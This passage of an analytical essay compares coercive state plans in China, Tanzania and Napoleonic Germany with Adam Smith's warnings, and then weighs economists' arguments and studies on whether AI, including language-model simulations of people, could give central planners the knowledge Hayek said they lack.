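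An engineer who guides a missile writes equations for its motion, picks a target and works out which settings of the controls will reach it. Song's group did the same for a population. In a simplified form of their equation, the number of births in year t is

B(t) = β(t) · Σ h(a) · W(a, t),

where the sum runs over all ages a. W(a, t) is the number of women of that age, h(a) is the share of her children that a woman typically has at that age, and β(t) is the average number of children per woman. A government cannot change how many women there already are, so Song treated β as the control. What couples want enters the equation only through β, and the planner sets β.

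Song's group first estimated the best population for China a century ahead and then worked out the birth limit that would produce it, according to Thornton (2026) in *Why Xi's Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing*. China had nearly a billion people at the time. According to Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, the group put the best number for about 2080 at 700 million or less, which would require women to have closer to one child than two. The group projected that if women went on having three children each, China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050. An opinion article in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) gives the projection for 2080 as 4.26 billion.

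A rough calculation shows where such figures come from. A woman who has three children has, on average, about 1.4 daughters who live to become mothers, so each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the last. Over a century, or about four generations, the population grows to about 3.8 times its original size. With two children per woman the ratio is about 0.93, and the population shrinks by about a quarter over the same period. The arithmetic is sound, but the alarming forecast assumes that couples will keep having the same number of children for a hundred years.

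The idea of a fixed limit came from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study for the Club of Rome, an international group that warned of exhausted resources. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy*, Greenhalgh (2003) argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, although the American media blamed the policy on a repressive communist regime.

Scholars disagree about how much Song mattered. Greenhalgh thinks he persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only one. The publisher of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* says a few aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policymaking. Whyte and colleagues point out that the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, because they wanted income per head to grow as fast as possible, and that Song gave them a scientific-sounding reason. They add that the record of the decision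 is still unclear. Vice premier Chen Muhua proposed the policy in 1979, and in September 1980 the party's Central Committee announced it in an open letter to party and Youth League members, as China Digital Times notes. Probably the leaders wanted a stricter limit anyway, and Song's projections made it look unavoidable.

The forecast was weak because Chinese fertility had just halved. Whyte and colleagues report that the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates fell from close to 6 around 1970 to between 2.7 and 2.8 at the end of the decade. At least 70 per cent of the decline between 1970 and the 2010s therefore came before the one-child policy.

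China's government was already using force to reduce births in the 1970s. Its "later, longer, fewer" campaign told women to wait until 23 to marry in the countryside and 25 in the cities. It required at least four years between births, and allowed two children in the cities and three in the countryside. Local workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles to catch unapproved pregnancies early, and pressed women to have abortions. They also threatened to deny extra children the household registration needed for ration coupons and schooling. Doctors inserted 6.17 million contraceptive coils in 1971 and 13.95 million in 1973. Whyte and colleagues think that economic growth and better access to contraception helped a little to lower births, but that coercion was the main cause. The steep fall in births does not suit Smith's argument well, because the government achieved it by pushing people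 against their wishes.

The stricter policy worked less well at first. Fertility dropped in 1980, then rose and fell for most of the decade. Thornton reports that by 1982 the birth rate was more than 25 per cent above its 1978 level. Two other government reforms encouraged births. A new marriage law made it easier for couples to insist on marrying young, and the average age at marriage fell by about two years. The government had also begun to return farming to individual households, and farmers wanted more children, especially boys, to work the land and qualify for more of it. In a 1982 directive, the party admitted that the old methods of control no longer suited the new conditions.

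Officials responded with a wave of compulsion in 1983, when doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. From 1984 the government relented and let couples in most of the countryside have a second child if their first was a girl. This was the kind of compromise Smith associated with Solon, a law that people could bear, but millions of women had undergone operations before the government adopted it. In the late 1990s local rules still limited nearly two-thirds of the population to one child.

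From the early 1990s, the Chinese government enforced its birth limits through its own officials, who could lose a promotion if their district exceeded its target, however well the local economy was doing. By 2005, according to Thornton, the birth-planning system employed more than half a million people, with another 1.2 million local cadres working in neighbourhoods and villages. Fertility fell below the level at which a population replaces itself. But China was also becoming richer, better educated and more urban, and these changes have lowered birth rates almost everywhere.

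The government's claim to have prevented 400 million births does not account for this. Whyte and colleagues traced the figure to a study that drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between the line and actual births as births prevented. This gave 338 million since 1970, which officials later raised to 400 million and credited to the one-child policy of 1980. On that line, China's birth rate in 1998 would have been 28.4 per thousand people. In 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits, the average had fallen to 22 by that year. The demographer Daniel Goodkind has since defended a total of about 400 million, which *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) disputes. The exact number cannot be settled, because nobody knows how many children couples would have had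 without limits.

The Chinese government kept the one-child policy longer than its designers had expected, as Wang, Cai and Gu (2013) note in *Population, Policy, and Politics*. When the 2000 census implied a fertility rate of only 1.22, officials dismissed the figure because they assumed that parents were hiding births. They had some reason to think so, since the policy's penalties encouraged parents to hide births and so made the government's own data less reliable. Leading demographers appealed for a change in 2004 and again in 2009. Wang, Gu and Cai (2016), in *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, judge that the change came at least ten years too late.

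In November 2013 China's government allowed couples a second child if either parent was an only child. Officials had feared a surge of births, but by August 2015 only 15.4 per cent of eligible couples had applied. All couples could have two children from 2016 and three from 2021. Births rose to 18.5 million in 2016, then fell to 7.92 million in 2025, even though the government had begun to pay parents. Under the one-child limit, many parents had used scans and abortion to make sure their child was a boy. By one reading of the 2010 census, there were over 20 million "missing girls".

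Thornton argues that China's one-child policy led families to want one child and to spend heavily on that child, so the government now has to undo preferences it helped to create. If she is right, people's principles of motion can change under pressure, which Smith doesn't discuss. Her argument is hard to prove, though, because South Korea and Taiwan never had a one-child rule and their fertility is also extremely low. China might have reached a similar point without one.

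### Compulsory villages in Tanzania

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted to end rural poverty. Most farmers lived scattered among their fields, which made it expensive to bring them schools, clinics and clean water. He also thought they could never afford or use tractors unless they lived together. In 1967 he proposed *ujamaa* villages, named after a Swahili word for familyhood, where people would live side by side and farm partly in common. He insisted that nobody could be forced into one.

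By 1973 only about two million people, roughly 15 per cent of the population, lived in such villages. That November Nyerere announced that living in villages was now compulsory, and the government set a deadline of the end of 1976. Officials used the militia, and sometimes the army, to move people. In some districts they burned or pulled down the old houses so that families could not go back. James C. Scott says in *Seeing Like a State* that at least five million people moved, though many went only a few miles. By 1977 the government counted about 13 million people in more than 7,000 villages.

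Nyerere lived modestly, cared about the poor, and spent six years trying to persuade them, so he was hardly one of Smith's arrogant princes. He had also stated Smith's rule about force as clearly as Smith did, but he abandoned it when it delayed his plan. Smith's humane reformer would have accepted the 15 per cent and tried to bring wells and schools to the people who stayed where they were.

The country suffered a severe food shortage in the middle of the campaign and spent heavily on imported grain. Scott reports that about 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming, so people had to walk a long way to reach good soil. Families also lost planting time when they moved. But there was also a drought in 1973 and 1974, and the state's marketing boards paid farmers so little that many had no reason to grow a surplus. Economists still disagree about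 how much of the shortage villagisation caused. The campaign did have some success in spreading primary schooling quickly, and by about 1980 most children of school age were enrolled.

Communal farming largely failed. Villagers put their effort into their own plots and did as little as they could on the shared fields. The government could put farmers where it wanted them, but it couldn't make them work hard for its goals, which is close to what Smith's chessboard comparison implies.

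Scott also offers an explanation for why officials kept making the same mistakes. They liked houses in straight rows along a main road, where visitors could see them and officials could reach them, whatever the soil was like. They wanted each field planted with a single crop in neat lines. Farmers had often mixed several crops in one field and kept plots on different kinds of land, so that a bad year for one would not ruin them. Officials saw this as disorder. Unlike Smith's watch-lover, they did not bear the consequences of their taste.

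Officials also measured success by how many people they had moved, without waiting to see how the villages fared. A district officer who settled everyone before the deadline looked efficient even if the harvest then failed, so the figures that reached the capital made the campaign look like a triumph.

Scott notes that the government largely spared the rich farming areas around Kilimanjaro and west of Lake Victoria, where farmers already lived close together and grew the export crops that earned the country foreign currency. They were also well represented in the civil service. Elsewhere people ran away, complied slowly or sold their crops illegally. Scott thinks these tactics made the campaign much less destructive than it might have been, and that the state had neither the strength nor the will to crush them.

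Tanzania had only one legal party, and in 1976 the government abolished the farmers' cooperative unions, so farmers had few ways to complain. When the state loosened its hold on farming in the 1980s, some people returned to their old land and found others using it. In 1992 the government passed a law that cancelled the older customary claims in the new villages. In 1994, more than twenty years after Nyerere's order, the Court of Appeal struck down central parts of the law, holding that the constitution protected those claims as property.

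### French reforms in Germany

French armies invaded Germany after 1792, took the left bank of the Rhine and held it for about nineteen years. They abolished the guilds and the lords' feudal rights there, and later introduced the French civil code, which made people equal before the law. Napoleon then created satellite states further east, such as the Kingdom of Westphalia, and introduced similar reforms there. These states lasted about six years. Joseph II had earlier attempted some of the same changes in his own lands but had to give many of them up.

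In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) used this episode to test an idea they attribute to Hayek, that institutions have to grow and nobody can successfully design them. They argue that the French chose which territories to occupy for military and ideological reasons, without regard to their economic prospects. The occupation can therefore serve as a rough experiment that compares territories that received a foreign plan with those that did not.

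They compared 19 German territories, eight of which the French had ruled for between three and nineteen years. No income figures survive, so they used the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000, which tends to rise as a region grows richer. The table gives the average share for the territories west of the Elbe, where conditions before the occupation were most alike.

| Year | French-ruled territories | Other territories west of the Elbe |
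|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| 1800 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 1850 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 35.6 |

Acemoglu and colleagues then estimated how much faster towns grew for each extra year of French rule, after allowing for lasting differences between territories and for changes that affected all of them. They found no effect by 1850. By 1900 each year of French rule was associated with an extra 0.63 percentage points, or 12 points for a territory held for nineteen years. They attribute the delay to the late arrival of industry in Germany, arguing that removing the guilds and feudal dues mattered only when there were new factories to build.

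French rule could have affected growth in other ways, so they also tried to isolate the effect of the reforms. For each territory they calculated the average number of years that four reforms had been in force: a civil code, the end of serfdom, the conversion of feudal landholding into ordinary ownership, and the end of compulsory guilds. They used the occupation to predict this average, which removes the influence of governments that reformed because their economies were already growing. Each extra year went with an increase of about 0.29 percentage points in the share of people living in towns.

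Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that radical reforms imposed from outside can succeed. They suggest that the French reforms may have worked because they were so sweeping that the old elites could not regain their position. Smith's advice to go slowly would then have been a mistake, since it gives privileged groups time to recover. But they admit that they have no evidence for this and that the gains are statistically significant in only some of their calculations. They add that faster growth would not show that the occupation was good for the people who lived through it. In a 2009 working paper, they went further and said the evidence did not support the view that institutions that evolve are inherently better than designed ones.

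By their own averages, the French-ruled territories were eight points ahead in 1900, but they were already more than three points ahead in 1800, when the French had held the Rhineland for only about five years and had not yet reformed anything further east. Part of the lead must have been older than the reforms.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, dispute the dates behind Acemoglu and colleagues' reform index. They drop the abolition of serfdom, because serfdom had practically disappeared in western Germany before the French came, and they redate 31 of the remaining 57 reforms. For example, they move equality before the law in southern Bavaria from 1900, the year of the German civil code, to 1818. The corrections hardly alter the index for the French-ruled territories, but they raise it a good deal for the others.

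| Territories | Index for 1850, Acemoglu and colleagues | Index for 1850, Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| French-ruled | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

If the corrected dates are right, the territories the French did not occupy reformed almost as early. But some of the corrections are debatable. Kopsidis and Bromley count the civil code in Prussian Westphalia as effectively in force from 1810, because Prussia never restored the old order. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, says that in 1815 landlords in most of Prussia regained the power to judge disputes among their former serfs, and kept it for decades.

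Kopsidis and Bromley also doubt that the French stayed long enough to change how people behaved. By their own population figures, about 14 per cent of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years, though they miscalculate the share as 5 per cent. Still, French rule ended within six years for most of the occupied population. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned and reversed most of the reforms.

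The episode is also a less clean test than it seems, because Napoleon made concessions that a man of system would not have made. Kopsidis and Bromley report that by 1810 he cared mainly about getting troops from his German allies and told them that his code did not suit Germany. He let nobles keep their feudal dues by treating the dues as ordinary property.

Kopsidis and Bromley offer coal as an alternative explanation of why towns grew. Railways and steelworks needed it from the 1840s, and much of Germany's coal lay in the Rhineland and the Ruhr, which the French had happened to occupy. They estimate that each additional million tons mined went with a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in the share of people living in towns. Acemoglu and colleagues had already found that leaving out the Ruhr made little difference, but they kept the Rhineland in their sample, and it also had coal. Kopsidis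 and Bromley also say that the first regions to industrialise were well ahead before the French Revolution.

With only 13 territories west of the Elbe, the usual formulas make estimates look more precise than they are. Using a method better suited to few cases, Edwards finds that the figure of 0.63 for 1900 could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.73 and 2.18. For a territory that the French had held for nineteen years, the share of people living in towns could therefore be anywhere from 33 percentage points lower to 41 points higher. He concludes that the data cannot show whether French rule helped. By the same reasoning, they cannot rule out that it did harm.

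Edwards then turns to 447 Prussian counties with data on teachers' incomes, taxes, wages and employment. Western Prussia had weaker landlords and more rural industry than the east long before 1792, and the French occupied mostly the west. Two other economists, Lecce and Ogliari, had found in these data that the reforms helped the counties culturally closest to France. Once Edwards allows for how far west a county lay and for older regional differences, the benefit disappears, and the estimated effect is, if anything, slightly negative.

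So the German case does not prove that an imposed plan can make a country richer. But neither side found the lasting damage that a critic of designed institutions would expect, even though the French acted quickly and by force. People suffered from plunder, conscription and war during the occupation, which the share of people living in towns does not measure.

### Where the harm came from

The French mostly removed privileges, while the Chinese and Tanzanian governments told people how to live. Once the guilds were gone, anyone who wanted to open a workshop could do so. The state did not need to inspect every household, because people were acting on their own motives. When Prussia took over the Rhineland in 1815, local merchants and officials fought successfully to keep the French codes. In Smith's terms, the reforms agreed with the "principle of motion" of many people there, even though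 a foreign army had imposed them.

A limit on births goes against the wishes of every couple that wants another child, and the government has to enforce it again in each new marriage, which is why China needed so many officials. But the content of a plan does not fully explain its results. Turgot faced riots after he removed controls, and China's campaign of the 1970s halved fertility even though it prescribed conduct.

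The power to resist was badly distributed in all three cases. In Germany the people who lost most were lords and guild masters, who could have blocked reform for a long time without the French army's presence. In China and Tanzania the heaviest burden fell on rural women and poor farmers, who had no independent body to speak for them, while the influential growers of Kilimanjaro kept their homes. The kind of body Smith valued as a check on innovation might have protected many Tanzanians from the order of 1973, but in Germany such bodies kept apprentices and peasants down.

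The cases also differ in how far mistakes could be undone. The restored ruler of Hanover could bring back the guilds, and a Tanzanian farmer could at least try to reclaim his field, but most of the sterilisations of 1983 were permanent. Smith advises slowness for every large reform, but the case for it is strongest when a plan could harm people irreversibly.

Smith's prediction is wrong if it means that force always brings visible disorder. China's economy grew quickly under the one-child policy and the state became stronger, while Tanzania stayed at peace. These governments caused misery without much disorder, and officials in the capital, who were counting births and villages, could easily overlook it. A government that judged its plan by the absence of unrest would have seen little wrong.

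A weaker form of Smith's prediction fits the cases better. Suffering was greatest where a plan required many people to act against strong wishes, and where they could neither refuse nor make the government listen. Speed mattered less than Smith thought. The French changed the law of the Rhineland in a few years, where parts of the old order were already dying. Still, Prussia's slower reform gives Smith some support. Prussia began to free its serfs and end its guild restrictions by its own laws from 1807, took until about 1850 to finish the land reforms, and shows no clear sign of having done worse than the territories that the French reformed. But it had been debating these reforms since the later eighteenth century, and it acted only after Napoleon defeated it in 1806.

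## Can AI give planners the knowledge they lacked?

Hayek thought a central office could not use what the man on the spot knows, because any report leaves out too much of it. AI systems can now read sales records, transcribe conversations and analyse camera footage in quantities that no ministry could handle, so some economists think his argument is now much weaker. Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who studied the French reforms in Germany, suggested in Project Syndicate in 2023 that AI may have changed the debate.

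Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the strongest case that AI could give planners this knowledge. They imagine AI that can do all the mental work people do, and ask whether a business would then do better making decisions centrally or locally.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can spell out, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally they divide the proceeds, and anyone who could do well without the others gets a larger share.

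Which arrangement works better depends on two quantities. A manager's extra effort is worth more when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it directs only one, and the coordination gain, λ, is the ratio of the two values. If joint buying and advertising double the effort's value, λ is 2. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the one-café value that the manager could still realise alone.

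The three divide the proceeds by a rule that economists call the Shapley value. They join the business in random order, and each receives whatever his arrival adds. The managers can cooperate only through headquarters. A manager therefore works alone in half of the possible orders, pairs up with headquarters in a sixth, and completes the group in a third. Let v be the value of a little extra effort when he works with headquarters and one café, and V its value when all three work together. His reward for that effort is

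- V/3 + v/6 + αv/2 if he owns his café
- V/3 + λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés.

In the second case he has no café to run alone, so he loses the last term, but he gains from coordination. His reward is larger under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6, and if α is 0.5, it must exceed 2.5. Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns both cafés, so central ownership is better whenever λ exceeds this threshold. It can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters enough.

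Now suppose that running a café takes local knowledge that only its manager has. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with only one manager it cannot use the other's café. The first manager's reward then no longer includes the coordination gain, so he gets nothing for giving up his independence. Headquarters has no more reason to make an effort than it would under local ownership. Local ownership is therefore always better in this case, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer this result as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

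If an AI system can learn what the manager knows, headquarters can acquire his knowledge as it might acquire his oven, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. AI would then remove an obstacle to central ownership, but whether central ownership is better would depend on how much the cafés gain from coordination.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is already removing the obstacle. Software can turn old paper records into data, learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts, and find patterns people would miss, as in fraud detection. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find such preferences in its sales data.

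Headquarters also has to process all this information. If it can handle only K of the N cafés at a time, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés, 2.5 if it can handle five, and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI that processes more information raises K and so lowers the λ required.

The model leaves out how headquarters gets the knowledge. A manager who tells headquarters everything he knows loses his bargaining power, so he has good reason to withhold some of it. AI that learns from recordings of his work may not need his cooperation, but then he has less reason to learn anything new. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentives to build their skills.

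### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of retail sales and jobs fell from about a half to a third. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

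These changes fit the theory, but most of them happened before modern AI, and a chain can grow while leaving many decisions to its stores. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention a more direct test, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in 2025. The shop did not make a profit, though Claude has improved a great deal since then.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that AI could also move decisions away from the centre. In a franchise, he says, the people at headquarters who understand marketing and supply chains have much of the unwritten know-how, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also expects the technology to spread widely. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults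 under 65 were using generative AI.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards, but they expect the gains from coordination to favour the centre. Nobody yet knows which will happen, and the outcome will depend partly on who has access to the strongest systems. Goldfarb is also uneasy drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of a firm. If that step were sound, he says, his own argument would equally predict a new age of small-business capitalism.

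### Prices from outside the firm

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt that conclusions about planning a firm apply to a whole country. He draws on the American economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that a firm can plan only because it can see prices in markets outside it. A café chain knows what coffee and rent cost because other businesses bid for them. A single firm that owned the whole economy would have no outside buyers, so it could not tell which of its activities were worth the materials they used. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model does not address this problem, because it assumes everyone knows the value of the proceeds.

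Davidson's historical example supports him less well. General Motors had set up elaborate central controls by 1924, when a downturn revealed that it had no reliable figures for its car sales. Its president, Alfred Sloan, made dealers report their sales and hired an outside firm to supply data on new registrations. But General Motors was missing a count of cars, not a price, and it solved the problem by collecting better data, as an optimist about AI would recommend.

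Planners could also set prices themselves, as Lange proposed, and AI would help them answer some of Hayek's objections. A board with today's computers could set a separate price for each quality and place, and reset millions of prices every hour. It would still struggle to tell whether a factory with no rivals was producing as cheaply as possible.

### Is planning too hard to compute?

Critics of AI planning often combine three claims that need separate answers. They say that making a plan takes too much computing, that the facts a planner needs do not exist until people act, and that the plan changes the facts it relies on.

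The claim about computing is the weakest. In the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026), Alex Chalmers writes that in 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities, who balked at the cost. Lange later described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, and thought a computer could solve the planner's equations almost at once.

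Lange was right about simple plans. Suppose making a ton of steel takes a ton of coal, making a ton of coal takes 0.2 tons of steel, and households want 70 tons of steel and 50 of coal. If x is the output of steel and y the output of coal, then x = 0.2y + 70 and y = x + 50, so the country must make 100 tons of steel and 150 of coal. The economist Wassily Leontief devised this method for whole economies. Most industries buy directly from only a few others, so the equations are quick to solve. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) solved equations of this kind for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second.

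The calculation gets much harder when the plan contains many yes-or-no decisions, such as which factories to build. Many such problems are "NP-hard", meaning they are at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay cites the writer Senchal, who argues that socialism must fail for this sort of reason.

In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with its size. Lance Fortnow reported the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published a refutation of its own. A critic can therefore no longer argue that planning must take exponential time because 3-SAT does, but he can still say that nobody knows a fast method for NP-hard problems. Whether one exists, the question known as P versus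 NP, remains open. Even a method that beats exponential time can be useless in practice. For example, one that took 2 to the power of n/log n steps would need about 2¹⁰² steps for a problem of size 1,024, which is far beyond any computer.

The argument that the best plan is too hard to compute was never very strong, because it concerns the worst case, and a planner might be content with a good plan. It also applies to markets. If trading reliably led to the best allocation, a planner could simulate the trading, though he would still have to get the data.

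### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero also examined a computer program that compares a planner with two markets in an invented economy of 150 sectors. The planner sees demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, works out what every sector must produce, and puts essential goods first. In the markets, 140 firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. One market, called the "meta-market", has extra hedging against shortages. The program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights.

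Over ten simulated economies, the planner's average loss was 0.1018, against 0.2679 for the meta-market and 0.3072 for the ordinary one. The planner had the lowest loss in all ten, in five further economies that the program had held back as a test, and in another hundred that Fernández Salguero generated. A search found no conditions in which a market did better, though the results were close when supplies were very short.

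Fernández Salguero warns that these results do not show that planning is better, and lists design choices that favoured the planner:

- The planner uses the table of which sectors need which inputs, but the firms do not.
- The program scatters the firms among the sectors at random. In a typical run, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm at all, and no firm could enter them.
- The planner violates nobody's rights, because the program fixes that score at zero.
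- The planner has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand, and the scoring rewards exactly that. The markets have no such rule.
- The program marks several of its safety checks as passed without testing anything.
- Four of the five test economies are of the same types as the original ten.

The lack of firms alone could explain much of why the markets did poorly. More important for Hayek's argument, the program also gives the planner the true production table, every sector's capacity and a regional summary of local information. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a planner could discover this information. Fernández Salguero concludes that computation no longer limits planners and that collecting honest data is much harder.

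### Knowledge that people create by acting

Davidson, by contrast, doubts that the data exist to be collected. He borrows an example from Lynne Kiesling, who asks what you would pay for a can of sparkling water. Most people could not say. At an airport, with a free drinking fountain nearby, you might refuse to pay $1.99, but after a five-mile walk on a hot day you might gladly pay $1.49. On this view, a preference forms only when somebody has to choose, so no survey could record it beforehand.

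Chalmers makes the same argument about new products. In 1979 Akio Morita, a founder of Sony, launched the Walkman over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's market research had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but people began to want one partly because it existed.

Davidson adds that AI cannot be an entrepreneur because it learns from past data and so cannot "think" outside the box. This claim is too strong, since an AI system found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was in nobody's data. But a computer can check a proof without asking anybody, while Sony had to put the Walkman on sale to find out whether people would buy it. A better argument is that some facts come only from trying ideas out, however clever the person or machine that thinks of them.

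This does not show that private owners have to be the ones who try new products. A ministry with good AI could make a thousand Walkmans, offer them in ten towns and learn a great deal. A market adds many independent people who can each decide that something is worth trying. An inventor whom one investor turns down can go to another, but under a single planner he has nowhere else to go. Chalmers also points out that an entrepreneur who is wrong loses his own money, whereas a whole society bears the loss from a planner's mistake.

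Chalmers also thinks AI will miss some of what people already know. A bank manager may sense that a customer who wants more time to repay a loan is hiding something, though she could not list the clues. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, but somebody would first have to decide what to record, and might leave out a clue such as the handshake. He admits that people once said similar things about driving, which computers now do well, but he thinks reading people is a different kind of task. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay replied that predictions of this form "have not had a great decade". The reader's objection is stronger, because Chalmers gives no reason why more recordings and better models could not narrow the gap.

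### A plan that changes what it measures

Chalmers ends by arguing that an economy depends on its members' expectations, which shift when a planner observes them and intervenes, so the planner has no fixed economy to model. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly thinks AI is unlikely to predict outcomes in complex systems, where the parts influence one another.

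Neither argument shows that prediction is impossible, since work on performative prediction found that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of his own forecast. But if a planner wanted to replace a whole economy at once, his AI would have learned from the prices and habits he was about to abolish.

Even if nobody can plan everything, a government with AI might plan far more than governments do today. The reader who doubted Chalmers's predictions about AI also compares an ant colony with a human body. Neither has a central plan for every part, but the body is much more centralised, and the reader thinks AI could make society more like a body.

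### Can language models predict how people will respond?

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so some researchers hope to use them as stand-ins for the public. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) proposes simulating a population to find out, for example, whether people would drive less under a carbon tax. A planner who could do this reliably would know much about people's principles of motion before he acted against them.

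Some evidence is encouraging. According to a review in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, and often did better than human experts. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulations of people got the direction of effects right in three foreign-policy experiments but could get their size wrong.

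A planner may need to predict an average, such as how many people will get vaccinated, or an individual choice, such as whether Anna will. He may also need to predict an effect, such as how many more people will get vaccinated if he pays them. Suppose 70 per cent would get vaccinated without payment and 75 per cent with it. A model that predicts 72 per cent in both cases is nearly right about the averages, but a planner who relied on it would conclude that paying people has no effect.

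Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested all three kinds of prediction on two field experiments that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They described each participant and his treatment to a language model, which estimated the probability that he would get vaccinated. They trained some models further on related studies, and others on a pilot sample of a fifth of the trial's participants. They checked the predictions against the choices of participants whose data they had held back. The table shows results for Sweden, where one group received 200 kronor for getting vaccinated.

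| Forecast | Effect of the payment (percentage points) | Typical error over all five treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 4.7 | |
| Four models trained on related studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | 8.0 to 19.1 |
| Four models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| The pilot's own estimate, without a model | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| "No treatment has any effect" | 0 | 2.3 |

Models that had not seen the pilot were sometimes wrong about the vaccination rate by as much as 75 points. After training on it, they predicted most groups' rates about as well as sampling error allowed, but their predictions of effects were no better than assuming that nothing would work. The trial is also imprecise, since chance alone could produce a typical error of up to 3.5 points. The models may therefore have learned something that the test could not detect, but a planner could not know this. GPT-4o, with no extra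 training, came close to the payment effect at 4.2 points, but it may have seen the published result.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used much more data. Three language models simulated 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with eleven messages about climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard statistical methods, with an average error of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, against 23 to 24. But their errors about the effects of the messages were about twice as large as those of the statistical methods, at about 9 points against 4.

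A planner who tried to improve these simulations could make them worse. Li and Ji chose the prompt that best matched the answers of people who had seen no message, as a government would have to do before launching a campaign. With this prompt, errors in the predicted effects of messages grew in eight cases out of nine. For one model's predictions of what people would do, the error rose from 8 points to 44.

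The models were worst at predicting behaviour, because they overstated how closely people's actions match their stated beliefs. Among the real participants, belief in climate change and environmental action had a correlation of only 0.11. In the simulated answers it was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. A reformer who relied on the models would mistake a change in people's opinions for a change in their conduct.

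AI simulations of individuals are less accurate than they first appear. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes "digital twins", simulations of real people built from their answers to long questionnaires. The twins' accuracy was 88 per cent of the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers. On new kinds of question, however, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated was about 0.20, and the twins' answers tended towards the average.

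Part of the difficulty is how researchers measure success. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains that some studies compare answers across questions for each person, and others compare people on each question. Most people like holidays more than tax forms, so a simulation that gave everyone the average answer would do well on the first measure without telling one person from another. For the same reason, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured an individual's personality.

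The vaccination trials show that predicting individuals requires relevant data about them. The Swedish questionnaire included four questions about attitudes to vaccines, and models trained on the pilot cut the error by 15 to 17 per cent, compared with giving everyone in a group the same probability. A simple statistical formula using the same four answers did just as well. In Ghana, whole villages tended to accept or refuse vaccination together, so learning which pilot villages had accepted gave the models almost no information about the others.

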